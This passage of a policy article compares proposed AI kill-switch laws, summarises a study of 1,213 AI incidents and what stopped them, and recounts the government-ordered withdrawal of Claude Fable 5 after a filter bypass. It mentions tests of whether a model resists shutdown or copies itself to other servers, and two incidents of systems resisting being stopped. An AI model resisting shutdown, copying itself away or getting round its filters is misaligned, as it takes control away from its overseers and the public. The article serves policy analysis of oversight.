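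Developers would still be responsible for containing a problem, and the state would step in only if they failed or refused. Developers would also prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the procedures would cover training runs, agents and users' access, and that independent testers would regularly check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy its components to other servers. The agency acknowledges that a model already on someone else's servers is hard to disable.

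| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Earliest point for an order | After a covered incident | When a catastrophe is imminent |
| Does a challenge suspend the order? | Not a request to the secretary | Only if a court agrees |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
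| End of the order | No provision | When the imminent danger has passed |

California's proposal allows action earlier, which is an important advantage if the harm would be irreversible. It also relies more on predictions by officials, who will sometimes stop a model that would have done no harm.

The reporting deadlines matter because officials can't stop a system they don't know about. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A 15-day deadline would have run until 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last known version of the model. Under a 48-hour deadline, the state would have known by 22 July, while at least two versions were still available.

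The recommendations aren't binding, and the state currently has no power to shut down a model in this way. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority", CalMatters reports.

Congress could also limit what California may do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would in its original form stop states from adding obligations on incident reporting and outside audits, both central to California's plan. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast had found no new bill text by late November.

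### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often harmful AI systems are stopped, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified 1,400 incidents according to fixed instructions, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set before applying them to the full collection. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

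In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The company stopped it in 76 cases, a government agency in 58, a court in 41, a platform or cloud provider in 34, and a technical cutoff inside the system in only 32. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is typical of the cases where the company stopped the system. Microsoft took it offline within a day in 2016 because it was producing racist messages.

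Of the 972 cases without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but Perez found that 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. For example, American courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, for years despite evidence of racial bias. Turning it off would have been easy, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else ordered it. The technology was missing in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, where the car had no system that could recognise the white trailer ahead in time.

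The type of harm makes a large difference:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases involving agents, meaning systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. A law that only lets an official order a stop would therefore have done little in most of these cases. The duty to build and maintain a kill switch, which both the federal bill and California's recommendations include, is more relevant to agents than the power to order its use. However, 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about systems like the invoice agent.

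Agents were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

The 80% figure reflects how rarely anyone interrupted a reported harm, not how often AI systems escape control. The database mostly contains things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez also didn't count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted this as no stop.

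The finding about missing authority is less robust. Perez's instructions classified deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap because platforms mainly lacked a duty to remove them, although he also recorded that reliable screening was not technically feasible. Moving 190 of the 506 cases to the technical side would make the two groups equal. The legal side includes 236 informational cases, so reclassifying deepfakes alone could come close to equalising the groups. The low legal share for physical harms doesn't depend on this choice.

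The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases and on what could have stopped it in about 60%. Some agreement is bound to occur by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, a common measure called Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. These imply chance agreement of about 63% and 41%, so the models did clearly better than chance but often read the same incident differently. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The broad pattern is probably sound, since it also holds among the cases where both models agreed from the start, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

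Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, and neither is a strong example. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. The data ends in May 2026, before the summer's attacks by AI agents, so it is a poor guide to how often systems will resist being stopped in future.

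### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government has taken a leading AI model away from its users once, without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The department used its powers over exports and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers.

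The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's filters. It gave no specific national-security finding and did not publish the order. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

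The dispute is hard for outsiders to judge because the government didn't publish its evidence. If other models could do the same things, withdrawing these two would have reduced the danger only slightly. But an official who saw a working method for removing the safeguards from such a capable model had some reason to act before investigating, particularly if the method was easy to copy.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government relaxed its restrictions in stages. Access began to return on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

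### Arguments over government shutdown powers

Supporters of a shutdown power argue that a company shouldn't be the only judge of when its own product is too dangerous to run. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes one supporter who points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Another supporter argues that companies able to stop their agents will sell them more quickly and in markets where mistakes are more serious. If this is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build kill switches, but a law would still help with those that delay.

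The Fable 5 case also supports passing a specific law. The government acted without one, so leaving the law as it is doesn't stop officials from shutting systems down. A statute could at least require them to state their evidence, choose a measure that fits the danger and answer to a court. The export order forced a cruder result than the problem required, because it sorted people by nationality when the concern was a particular method of misuse. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary could have ordered Anthropic to suspend that pattern of use, but only if the bypass counted as a covered incident.

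Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by Lawfare, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would use it, since it names one secretary and two officials to consult. It is much less clear about when a shutdown would be justified, because the category of unintended goals is broad. An order could cover anything from one account to a model that thousands of companies use, and proportionality is the only guide to what it should shut off.

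TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses that have built a model into their daily work could suffer even if they had done nothing wrong. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't repeat this requirement for individual orders, where it would matter most.

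A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Before the Fable 5 order, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wanted to limit how the government used its technology, and the two sides were in court over it. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was retaliation, because the evidence was secret. Requiring the government to publish its reasons soon after an order, with sensitive details removed, would make abuse easier to detect.

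There is also the practical objection that officials will usually know less about a system than the people who run it, and depend on those people to carry out the order. Perez therefore proposes that regulators and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. He also wants emergency powers over infrastructure, because an agent's program and its model often run on servers that belong to different companies. None of the laws he surveyed provides a way to halt an agent at several points at once. Even with these additions, an order to the developer would have little effect on open weights that others have already downloaded.

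On balance, the duty to maintain a working kill switch is easier to defend than the power to order its use. The duty addresses the gap that Perez found for agents, leaves the decision to stop a system with the operator in ordinary cases, and is difficult to use against political opponents. The power to order a stop is still useful when a company refuses to act, but its value depends much more on limits that the federal bill only partly provides.

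### Who may allow a restart

Under European machinery law, a machine may restart after a stop only if someone deliberately starts it, apart from the two exceptions. Releasing an emergency stop button must not start the machine, only make a start possible again. The person who releases the button and the person who presses "start" can therefore be different people with different duties.

None of the forty AI instruments that Perez surveyed fully explains when a stopped system may run again. The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves this unclear, setting no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. Suppose the secretary orders a model shut down on 1 March and the company repairs the fault by 10 May. The 48 hours for asking the secretary to reconsider ended on 3 March, and the 60 days for going to court ended on 30 April. The secretary could presumably still withdraw the order, but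 the bill wouldn't require it even if the repair worked.

California's recommendations would require officials to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed. This protects developers better, but a model that is switched off is no longer an imminent danger, so a developer could ask for the order to end before anyone had found the fault. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order, and making the restart depend on its findings would be safer.

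The return of Fable 5 was better in this respect, because Anthropic first had to block the method that had caused the problem. But the two sides worked out this requirement as they went along, and another company couldn't have looked up what it would need to prove.

The clearest restart rule was in the PAUSE Act, a Californian bill on companion chatbots that did not become law. If a user twice expressed a credible crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote and decided what to do. The rule applied to a single conversation, which is far simpler than a model with millions of users, but a law on larger systems could also specify who decides on a restart and what they must review first.

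Such a law would also have to specify whether a stop order ends or continues if officials don't act. If an order expires after, say, 14 days unless officials renew it, they have to keep justifying the stop, and a dangerous model may restart because they were slow. If the order lasts until the company proves that the model is safe, a harmless model may stay off for months. A reasonable compromise would be for orders imposing limited measures, such as blocking one capability, to expire automatically, and for a complete shutdown after a serious incident to last until someone other than the developer had checked the repair. An official would then have to decide by a fixed date, based on that check, whether to allow a restart, and the company could challenge a refusal in court.
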